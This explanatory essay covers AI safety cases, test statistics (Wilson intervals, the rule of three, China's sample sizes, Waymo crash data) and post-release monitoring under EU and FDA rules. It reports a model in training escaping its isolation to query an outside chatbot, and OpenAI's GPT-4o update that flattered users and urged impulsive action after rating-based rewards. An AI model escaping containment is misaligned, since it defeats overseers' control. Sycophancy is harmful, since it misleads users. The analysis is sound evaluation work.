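A safety case is meant to explain why test results show that a system is safe, which even a complete test report doesn't do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. The claim might be that releasing a model won't materially raise the risk of a novice causing serious biological harm. The evidence might be a benchmark score and an uplift study. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including why someone would have to be able to do the proxy task (the task tested in place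 of the harmful one) to cause the harm.

Developers can easily leave out the argument that connects their evidence to their claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. Without an argument linking the two, a reviewer can dispute only the test score.

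Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them for both self-regulation and regulation of the most capable models. The UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks.

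OpenAI moved in the same direction after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge unpredictably and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

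On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company now controls its models from training to release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, isolates it, blocks dangerous requests and monitors what it does. It argues that if one of these layers of protection fails, another will prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone in time to step in.

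On 20 September, a model in training got past its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. The incident supports the argument's claim that monitoring will notice an escape, but counts against its claim that people will step in quickly. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this doesn't shorten the time people need to decide to give the order.

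### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had written a safety case for the aircraft in 2004–05, but the review of the accident found that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a "tick-box" exercise.

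Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the review, later told the nuclear industry that people working under this system had come to put "paper safety" ahead of making aircraft safer. Haddon-Cave (2017) listed several of its faults, including excessive length, obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that looked only at process.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to safety cases more generally. Her *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* criticizes safety efforts for starting too late and focusing on compliance instead of building safety into the system. Her best-known objection is that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook the rest. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas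 industry* calls the result a "Paperwork Culture", in which staff write elaborate arguments and spend little time making the system safer.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry but reject the complaint that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. That reply works less well for AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which Habli co-wrote, finds that AI safety cases mostly do come at the end and argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where a system is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, rather than because planes didn't crash in tests.

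One remedy for confirmation bias is to list the argument's defeaters, the reasons it could fail. In the biological example, they might include a misuser who gets more out of the model than the testers did, a novice who gets expert help, and someone who publishes a new way around the safeguards a month after release. The developer must then produce evidence against each defeater or admit that it remains open. Because a developer tends to list the defeaters it can answer, someone independent should add to the list.

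A challenger needs time, access to the underlying evidence and the power to delay a release, as well as independence. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave's review found that QinetiQ had signed off the work without checking it properly. The review also proposed calling the documents "risk cases", to keep attention on what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. The new name would probably have made little difference to contractors who already believed that the aircraft was safe.

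Mukundan and colleagues propose a related document, the "Validity Case", for AI systems that make claims about people, such as hiring tools. It specifies in advance what happens if the justification fails. The institution might have to narrow the tool's use, collect more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions it has already made. These possible consequences give the institution a reason to take seriously any defeater, meaning evidence or an argument that undermines the justification.

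### How much testing can a regulator demand?

Developers could always run another test, but EU law limits how many the AI Office can require. Under the principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to the AI Act's requirements for the most capable models.

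A suitable measure must be at least minimally effective. A biology quiz on which every recent model gets full marks isn't suitable, however easy it is to run, because the result can't change anyone's mind. A measure is necessary if nothing less burdensome would work equally well. If having experts read 50 of the model's answers would reveal as much as a three-month trial, the regulator can't justify the trial.

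A testing requirement is balanced only if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. Suppose an uplift study costs $2 million and has a 1% chance of revealing a danger that cheaper tests missed. If acting on that discovery would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, the study is worth $10 million and the regulator can reasonably demand it. For a small developer whose model is much weaker than others already on the market, the chance might be one in 100,000, which would make the study worth only $10,000.

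Nobody knows these probabilities well, and testing is the main way to learn them. A regulator can partly work around this problem by requiring cheap tests first, and expensive ones only where the cheap ones fail to rule out the danger. This works only if the cheap tests use strong elicitation. Otherwise, a developer that tests badly will get a low score and avoid the expensive tests.

Mougán and colleagues warn that without methods for deciding when an evaluation is proportionate, regulators could ask for too little as easily as too much. EU law gives regulators some discretion when the assessment is complex and a court would be no better placed to make it.

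Companies may reply that their product's benefits justify lighter testing. Mukundan and colleagues would count those benefits only as far as evidence supports the claim they depend on. For example, if an employer has never shown that its hiring tool measures diligence, it can't argue that the tool picks diligent workers so well that validating it isn't worth the expense.

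## How many test cases are enough, and where should they come from?

Even a test that measures the right thing can mislead if its cases are too few or come from the wrong places. The number of cases a developer needs depends on the claim. A few hundred patients are enough to show that a scan tool detects a disease in most people who have it, but showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million trials without a failure.

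### The uncertainty in 190 out of 200

Suppose the scan company tests its tool on 200 patients who have the lung condition, and the tool flags 190 of them. That is 95%, but another 200 patients would probably give a slightly different figure, because some cases are harder to spot than others. Statisticians call this variation sampling error, and a confidence interval shows how large it is likely to be. For a percentage like this one, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

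(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of patients the tool flagged (0.95), n is the number of patients (200), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 91% to 97%.

So 190 out of 200 doesn't establish the company's claim that the tool finds at least 95% of cases, since the true figure could easily be 92%. The tool would have to flag 197 of the 200 for the whole interval to lie above 95%. The company could test more patients, but halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many. Even with 1,900 out of 2,000, the interval is 94% to 96%.

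### No failures in 1,000 trials

A test with no failures at all looks much more reassuring, but it also leaves room for error. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

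This is the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have done a particular operation more than 30 times without a disaster. The rule also applies to drugs. *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* (Aronson) points out that an adverse reaction that nobody had in a trial of 1,000 people may still affect up to 0.3% of patients.

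An AI product that completes 1,000 trials without a failure may never fail in use, but the trials can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. A single failure in the 1,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.47%.

### China's fixed sample sizes

Few AI rules tell developers how many cases to test. China's standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), is an exception. It took effect in November 2025 and mainly covers services that could shape public opinion. The agency classes it as recommended, not compulsory, but it supports the official registration of these services, so providers probably can't ignore it. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped to draft it, though none of them signed the EU's Code of Practice.

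The last column of the table gives the 95% Wilson interval for a provider whose sample only just passes.

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | 95% interval at the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | 96% acceptable | 95.3% to 96.6% |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the items of each type | 98% acceptable | Very narrow for a large dataset |
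| Generated content | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable | 88.0% to 91.7% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused | 91.9% to 96.9% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused | 3.1% to 8.1% |

The 90% pass mark for generated content is in the main text of the standard. The sample sizes and the other pass marks in the table are in an appendix labelled "for Reference".

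Testing refusals in both directions is a good idea. A model that refused everything would pass the first refusal test and fail the second.

However, the pass marks do not account for sampling error. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% has about a one-in-six chance of scoring at least 90% on 1,000 questions. With three attempts, each on new questions, its chance of passing at least once would be over 40%. To keep the whole confidence interval above 90%, the authorities would have to require at least 919 acceptable answers instead of 900.

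An overall pass can also hide complete failure on one subject. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which range from discrimination and breaches of privacy to "incitement to subvert state power". The question bank needs at least 50 questions on promoting terrorism or extremism, so a random half of a 2,000-question bank might include only 25. A model that gave a bad answer to all 25 would still score 97.5% if it answered everything else well. For breaches of privacy, the minimum is 20 questions, of which about ten would be in the sample. Even if the model got all ten right, its failure rate on that subject could be as high as 26%. (The rule of three gives 30%, but it is inaccurate for so few trials.)

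The sections that set the pass marks give no reason for them. The hand check of training data may have a lower pass mark than the software check because people notice problems that keyword filters miss, but it is harder to guess why one bad answer in ten is acceptable. The questions are designed to provoke bad answers, so ordinary users would see far fewer than that. A justification would have to start from how many people ask such questions, what harm a bad answer causes, and how much of that harm the authorities are willing to accept. It would almost certainly lead to different pass marks for different risks, since an insulting generalisation about a profession does less damage than a recruitment speech for a terrorist group.

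A pass also gives little evidence about the dangers that worry EU regulators most, because none of the 31 risks is specifically about helping people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

### Fixed numbers or "representative" data?

The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice, by contrast, speak only of "sufficiently representative" data, "appropriate" accuracy and "large enough" samples.

An official can easily check whether a provider met a fixed minimum of 1,000 questions, but that number may be far too high for a simple product and far too low for a dangerous one, and it gives providers little reason to do more. The EU's wording, "sufficiently representative", can suit any system, but it lets the provider decide what it means, and experts could disagree about whether a test on 200 patients meets it.

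Regulators might do better to require that the lower end of the confidence interval be at least as high as the figure the company advertises, instead of fixing the sample size. To claim "at least 95%", a company whose tool scored 97% would then need about 460 patients with the condition, and one whose tool scored 96% would need about 1,800. A company that didn't want to pay for the larger test could advertise a lower figure.

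This rule would still depend on what the sample represents. A random sample of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 represents the bank, but the bank may be very different from the questions people ask.

### Why more cases may not help

The formulas for confidence intervals and the rule of three assume that the test cases are independent and resemble the cases the system will handle in use. If either assumption fails, adding more cases of the same kind makes the interval narrower without making it more accurate.

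Test cases have to be statistically representative of the inputs a system receives during use. Suppose the scan tool finds 97% of cases on modern scanners but 80% on portable ones. If 10% of the test scans come from portable scanners, the tool will score about 95%, but it will find only 88.5% of cases at a hospital that takes half its scans with portable machines. Another 10,000 test scans in the original proportions won't reveal the problem. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the same point about software in general, noting that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another.

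The number of test cases has to be calculated separately for small groups. In the earlier example, the tool flagged 31 of 40 ill patients over 75, a sensitivity of 78% with a 95% interval from 62% to 88%. A hospital can't tell from this whether the tool is slightly worse for older patients or misses more than a third of those who are ill. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take around 250 ill patients over 75. If 2% of people that age have the condition, finding 250 by scanning everyone would take about 12,500 scans, so the company would do better to search hospital archives for confirmed cases.

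Related questions also reduce the information a test provides. Language tests often ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage will get most of them wrong. If n answers come in groups of m, they provide about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent answers, where ρ measures how alike the answers within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 1,000 questions in groups of ten and ρ at 0.5, the test provides about as much information as 180 independent questions.

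*evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing AI tests, warns that allowing for such clusters can more than triple the standard error, the usual measure of sampling error. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to cutting the number of independent questions to a ninth. *evalci* credits the method to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024).

Running the same questions again creates clusters too. Many models choose their words partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Asking 200 questions five times each averages out this randomness, but if ρ is 0.8, the 1,000 answers give only about as much information as answers to 240 separate questions. According to *evalci*, two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. An investor who sees that a company's model beats a rival by one point should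 therefore ask how much the model's score varies between runs.

The questions may also have leaked into the training data. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 300 of 1,000 test questions and gets 60% of the others right. It will score 72%, with an interval of 69% to 75%, but would score only about 60% on new questions. Testing on new, private questions will help, but adding more from the same public source won't, since the model may have seen those too. A large gap between a model's scores on old and new questions is good evidence of leakage.

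Developers can cause the same problem deliberately, with good intentions. The Chinese standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If the second test uses the same questions, a better score may only show that the model has learned them. At least once a month, providers have to update the banks they use for the official checks, which reduces the risk if the new questions are different enough.

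Random sampling is least useful for estimating the risk from people who search for failures. If one prompt in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards, a tester who tries 1,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of finding nothing. Someone who automates the search and tries 300,000 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. A skilled attacker will learn from near misses and need fewer attempts. Once that person publishes the prompt, the failure rate for everyone who copies it may be close to 100%. When misuse is the concern, a company should report how much time and skill it took to break the safeguards, as well as the share of test prompts that got past them.

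### Failures too rare to test for

Some failures are so harmful that a developer has to show they are extremely rare. The requirement Littlewood and Strigini discuss most is that critical systems in passenger aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They calculate that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on a single computer.

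Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first and the rest are harder to find. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, an almost twelvefold increase in total testing time lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't simply add the failure-free hours before a fix to those after it. This problem is worse for AI developers, because retraining a model to remove one failure may change its behaviour elsewhere.

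*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that faster computers had let engineers simulate far more testing than they could in 1993. The main doubts had shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software used to check the results was correct.

The same thing happens when a developer tests a language model with millions of automated prompts. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 prompts, ten million prompts will produce about 100 dangerous answers. If the grading software catches 80% of them but also flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will flag 80 real failures along with about 10,000 false alarms, and miss the other 20 failures. People will then have to read every flagged answer to find the 80 real failures.

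Littlewood and Strigini say that the lowest failure rate that testing can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence available and how much someone is willing to spend. They deny having set a fixed limit, though other writers have credited them with one, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. When the evidence falls short of the requirement, they think the authorities should either not allow the system, allow it with limited confidence, or openly set a less strict requirement and defend it as a political decision about acceptable risk.

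Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect refuse to assign probabilities to design faults because they consider it infeasible and a temptation to self-delusion. Others have defended certifying aircraft software without proof that it fails at most once in a billion hours, on the grounds that such proof is impossible. I find Littlewood and Strigini's reply convincing. They argue that nobody can decide which engineering practices give better assurance without asking which lead to fewer accidents, and that is a question about probabilities.

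### How many miles must a driverless car drive?

Driverless cars show how much the number of test cases needed depends on the outcome being measured. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to support different claims with 95% confidence. Their benchmark was American human drivers in 2013.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no failures to show a rate no higher | Miles to estimate that rate to within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
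|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles also follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred during the test, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles in total.

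The amount of testing needed also depends on the confidence level required. Carmakers sometimes use 50% confidence for vehicle components, and at that level 64 million miles without a death would be enough. Regulators should choose the level deliberately, because a lower one means accepting a greater chance of being wrong.

More common outcomes take fewer miles to measure because the precision of an estimate depends on the number of events observed. To estimate a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a company needs to see about 96 events ((1.96 ÷ 0.2)²). At the rates for human drivers, 96 injuries would take 125 million miles and 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion. A safer car would need to drive even farther because it has fewer failures per mile.

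Ten years later, Waymo has data on this scale. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is roughly 180 crashes over the full distance, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Chance alone could plausibly put Waymo's figure anywhere between about 155 and 210, which is still far below the human figure.

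Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had 58, a reduction of 95%. This estimate is less certain because there were so few crashes, and the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths alone. Its cars have driven close to 275 million miles, but at the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance. That is too few to tell whether a fleet is much safer or just lucky.

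The comparison with human drivers is now a bigger worry for the injury figures than sampling error. About 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Crashes that set off an airbag need no such adjustment in Waymo's analysis, and they were 82% less common, so under-reporting probably doesn't explain much of the difference.

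The reduction in injury crashes also varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of that variation comes from the human benchmark, which ranges from 1.95 to 6.71 crashes per million miles, while Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86. A company could therefore report a larger reduction by expanding in places where human drivers crash more often.

Waymo did the analysis itself, but anyone can recalculate it from crash reports that federal rules require. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study of about 50 million miles found a smaller but still large difference, with Waymo's robotaxis having 68% fewer crashes per million miles than human drivers (1.28 against 4.06).

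These results cannot be extended to roads unlike those in the data. The comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways, in cities with hardly any snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison also combines every version of the software, so the newest release has driven far fewer than 271 million miles.

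Waymo had to put driverless cars on public roads to collect most of this evidence. Kalra and Paddock had concluded that test drives alone could never show before release that such cars were safe enough. They recommended pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in. Waymo bases its decision to release new software on a separate safety case and uses the crash data afterwards to check whether that process works.

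## What can monitoring after release detect?

Waymo can check its cars after release because injury crashes are hard to overlook and federal rules require it to report them. Most AI products fail less visibly. When the scan tool misses a patient, the hospital may not learn of the mistake for months. Monitoring can quickly show that a product's inputs have changed or that it has stopped working, but detecting a moderate loss of accuracy usually takes thousands of patients or users with confirmed outcomes.

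### What EU law requires after release

*Article 72* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to write a monitoring plan, include it in the technical file, and collect data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including the one on accuracy. The article doesn't specify how often to check or how large a fall in accuracy is cause for concern. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the plan. Makers of medical devices can add the elements the AI Act requires to the plans they already have under device law, provided the protection is equivalent.

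It is unclear how much this duty requires of providers before December 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendment, shows that lawmakers postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The articles on monitoring and incidents are elsewhere in the Act, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections contain both the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements a provider would monitor it against, so a provider could reasonably argue that it has nothing to monitor yet.

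If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the scan company sells its tool to private hospitals before August 2028 and never significantly changes the design, Article 72 may never apply, though device law will still require monitoring.

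Providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities. *Article 73*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets three time limits, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

- 15 days in general
- 10 days if someone has died
- two days for a widespread infringement of EU law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure

The provider must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This is a sensible rule for software, because an engineer who rushes out a fix may overwrite the version that failed.

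For medical devices, the AI Act limits incident reports to breaches of fundamental-rights law, and device law covers harm to patients. Under both laws, reporting depends on someone connecting the harm to the product. If the scan tool's sensitivity falls from 95% to 90%, it will miss 20 of every 200 ill patients instead of 10. Nobody can tell which ten the tool would previously have caught, and each one looks like the misses the company disclosed from the start. Incident reports work much better for failures that stand out even in a single case, such as software attaching a result to the wrong patient.

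### The FDA's reports and change plans

In the US, medical device manufacturers must tell the FDA, normally within 30 days, about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. These adverse-event reports can't establish a failure rate on their own because they don't show how many times the device was used. Twelve reports of missed cases could come from 1,000 scans or from a million.

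A significant change to a device normally needs a new application, so a company that finds a problem may have to apply again to fix it. Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can get certain updates authorised in advance. Its plan should include the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The company can then make the listed changes without applying again for each one (Brown and Szewczyk).

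The scan company might plan to retrain its tool on images from newer portable scanners, and to release the new version only if it flags at least 95% of ill patients in a fresh test. The company would probably still need a new application to extend the tool to a second disease. The plan makes it easier to act on monitoring results, but the FDA is authorising a procedure for versions that don't exist yet, and their performance will depend on how carefully the company tests them.

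The FDA has not settled what counts as good monitoring. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that many AI devices are tested mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The FDA asked hospitals, companies and the public which measures they use, over what period, how they define a decline in performance, and what prompts a closer look, all of which a monitoring standard would have to specify. The document proposed no policy, and the comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

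Much of what followed was further consultation. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices that also asked about monitoring after release. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA also plans to issue guidance on AI in fiscal 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

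Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that in December the FDA commissioned a system for tracking AI devices in use. The agency has authorised more than 1,600 of these devices, and regulators have had no central way to see how they perform once hospitals have bought them.

### Three kinds of drift

The FDA's request uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for much the same thing. Separating them helps because each shows up in different data.

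| What changes | Example with the scan tool | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A hospital buys portable scanners | Compare new scans with the test scans |
| The relation between inputs and correct answers | Doctors start counting an earlier stage of the condition as a case | Compare the tool's output with new diagnoses |
| The system itself | An update to the image-preparation software shifts the scores | Rerun a stored set of scans |

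Rerunning stored scans takes little effort because the company already knows the right answers. If the scores change when nobody meant to change the software, something in the system is different. But the stored scans came from the old scanners, so rerunning them won't reveal a problem with the new ones.

### The population stability index

Banks often use the population stability index to check whether today's loan applicants resemble the people in a credit model's original data. An analyst sorts the cases into bands, for example by age or by the model's score, and compares the share in each band then and now:

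PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ ÷ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the original share of cases in band i, aᵢ is the current share, and ln is the natural logarithm. By convention, an index below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and above 0.25 a major change.

Suppose the scan company sorts patients by the tool's score.

| Score | Share in the test | Share this month | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
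| Low | 60% | 50% | (0.5 − 0.6) × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.018 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 10% | 20% | (0.2 − 0.1) × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.069 |

The index totals about 0.09, which counts as little change by the customary thresholds, even though twice as many patients now get a high score. The thresholds also don't adjust for sample size. If a small clinic sorts 100 scans a month into ten bands and compares them with a large original sample, chance alone will produce an average index of about 0.09.

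The index can stay unchanged while accuracy falls. Suppose doctors start counting an earlier stage of the lung condition as a case, so that 250 of 10,000 patients are ill instead of 200. The tool still flags the 190 ill patients it flagged before, but only 10 of the additional 50. Its sensitivity drops from 95% to 80%, yet the index is zero because the scans and scores have not changed.

It can also miss a fault in the tool, because so few of the patients are ill. If a bad update halved the tool's sensitivity to 47.5% but left its false alarms at 10% of healthy patients, the share of scans it flags would fall only from 11.7% to 10.75%. With two bands, flagged and not flagged, the index would be about 0.001, a hundredth of the lowest threshold.

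On the other hand, the index can rise when nothing is wrong. If a hospital opens a clinic for younger adults and the share of patients under 40 goes from 10% to 40%, an index based on those two age groups reaches 0.54, more than twice the threshold for a major change. But if the tool reads young people's scans as well as everyone else's, patients are no worse off. A high index is a good reason to check the tool's accuracy on the new patients, but it can't replace that check.

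### How many patients does it take to notice a fall?

To measure accuracy, the company needs confirmed diagnoses. Suppose it wants to know if sensitivity has fallen from 95% to 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall (statisticians call this 80% power). The number of ill patients it needs is:

n = ((1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) ÷ (0.95 − 0.90))²

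The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate in a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall, and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The calculation gives about 150 patients who really have the condition. If 2% of patients have it, the company needs confirmed diagnoses for about 7,500 patients.

A hospital that scans 500 patients a month would take 15 months to reach that number. Twenty such hospitals could reach it together in about three weeks, but their combined sensitivity can hide a failure at one of them. If sensitivity drops to 60% at one hospital and stays at 95% at the other 19, the combined figure is still about 93%. Large drops are much easier to detect. Detecting a drop from 95% to 80% takes only about 22 ill patients, or 1,100 scans.

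The calculation is for a single check. A company that runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every month has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

Control charts, which factories have used since the 1920s, are designed for repeated checks. The company plots each month's sensitivity around a centre line at 95%, with limits three standard errors above and below. Suppose it gets 50 confirmed cases a month. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 50), or about 3.1 percentage points, so the lower limit is just under 86%. The chart signals a problem if the tool finds 42 or fewer of the 50. If sensitivity stays at 95%, false alarms will occur about once every 26 years. But if sensitivity falls to 90%, the chart has a 12% chance of signalling it in any given month, and the company will wait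 about eight months on average for a signal.

A cumulative-sum chart usually detects a small, lasting fall in sensitivity sooner, because it carries shortfalls over from one month to the next. With 50 cases a month, the company expects 2.5 misses at 95% sensitivity and 5 at 90%. Each month it could add that month's misses to a running total and subtract 3.5, never letting the total go below zero. The total keeps returning to zero if sensitivity is 95%, but at 90% it climbs by about 1.5 a month until it passes an alarm level the company chose beforehand.

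Control charts also work for figures that can be calculated without a diagnosis, such as the share of scans the software can't read. If that share jumps from 5% to 20%, a daily chart will probably show it within a day or two.

### Late, missing and biased diagnoses

The example so far assumes that the company promptly learns who was ill. If doctors take six months to confirm a case, and the company needs three months of patients to collect 150 cases, it will notice a fall from 95% to 90% after about nine months. By then, at 50 ill patients a month, the tool will have missed about 22 more people than it would have at 95%.

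Missing diagnoses are a worse problem, because they can make a tool that has become worse appear to have improved. Doctors follow up the patients the tool flags but send most of the others home. Suppose the tool finds 180 of 200 ill patients, a sensitivity of 90%, and doctors confirm all 180. Of the 20 it missed, only five return to the same hospital and get a diagnosis. The company therefore calculates a sensitivity of 97% from its records (180 of 185).

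The hospital could look for the other 15 by asking radiologists to reread a random sample of unflagged scans. However, only about one in 440 of those scans belongs to an ill patient, so a sample of 1,000 would contain two or three. Rereading mostly scans that scored just below the cut-off would be more efficient, as long as the company adjusts the results for this selection. Linking the records to a national disease register, where one exists, would identify patients who were diagnosed elsewhere.

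The results are biased when the tool influences the diagnosis. A radiologist who has already seen the tool's flag is more likely to agree with it. If the company treats that radiologist's reading as the correct answer, it is partly comparing the tool with itself. Having some scans read by radiologists who can't see the tool's output avoids this, but it takes up their time.

The company also depends on hospitals for all this information. Article 72 lets providers use data from the organisations that deploy their systems, but exempts sensitive operational data held by police forces. A company that sells face-recognition software to the police may therefore never find out how often the software picked the wrong person.

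### OpenAI's sycophancy update

Most chatbot conversations have no recorded right answer, such as a diagnosis, so developers watch how users react. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains in unusual detail why the company's tests didn't prevent the release.

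OpenAI had run its usual tests of mathematics, coding, chat and safety, asked experienced staff to try the model, and given it to a small number of users. The test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the staff thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy. It decided to trust the users' reactions over its staff's doubts.

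OpenAI finished releasing the update by Friday 25 April. Its staff watched early use and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

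The user trial had much the same weakness as the training. OpenAI had started to reward the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial then measured success partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please users would naturally score well.

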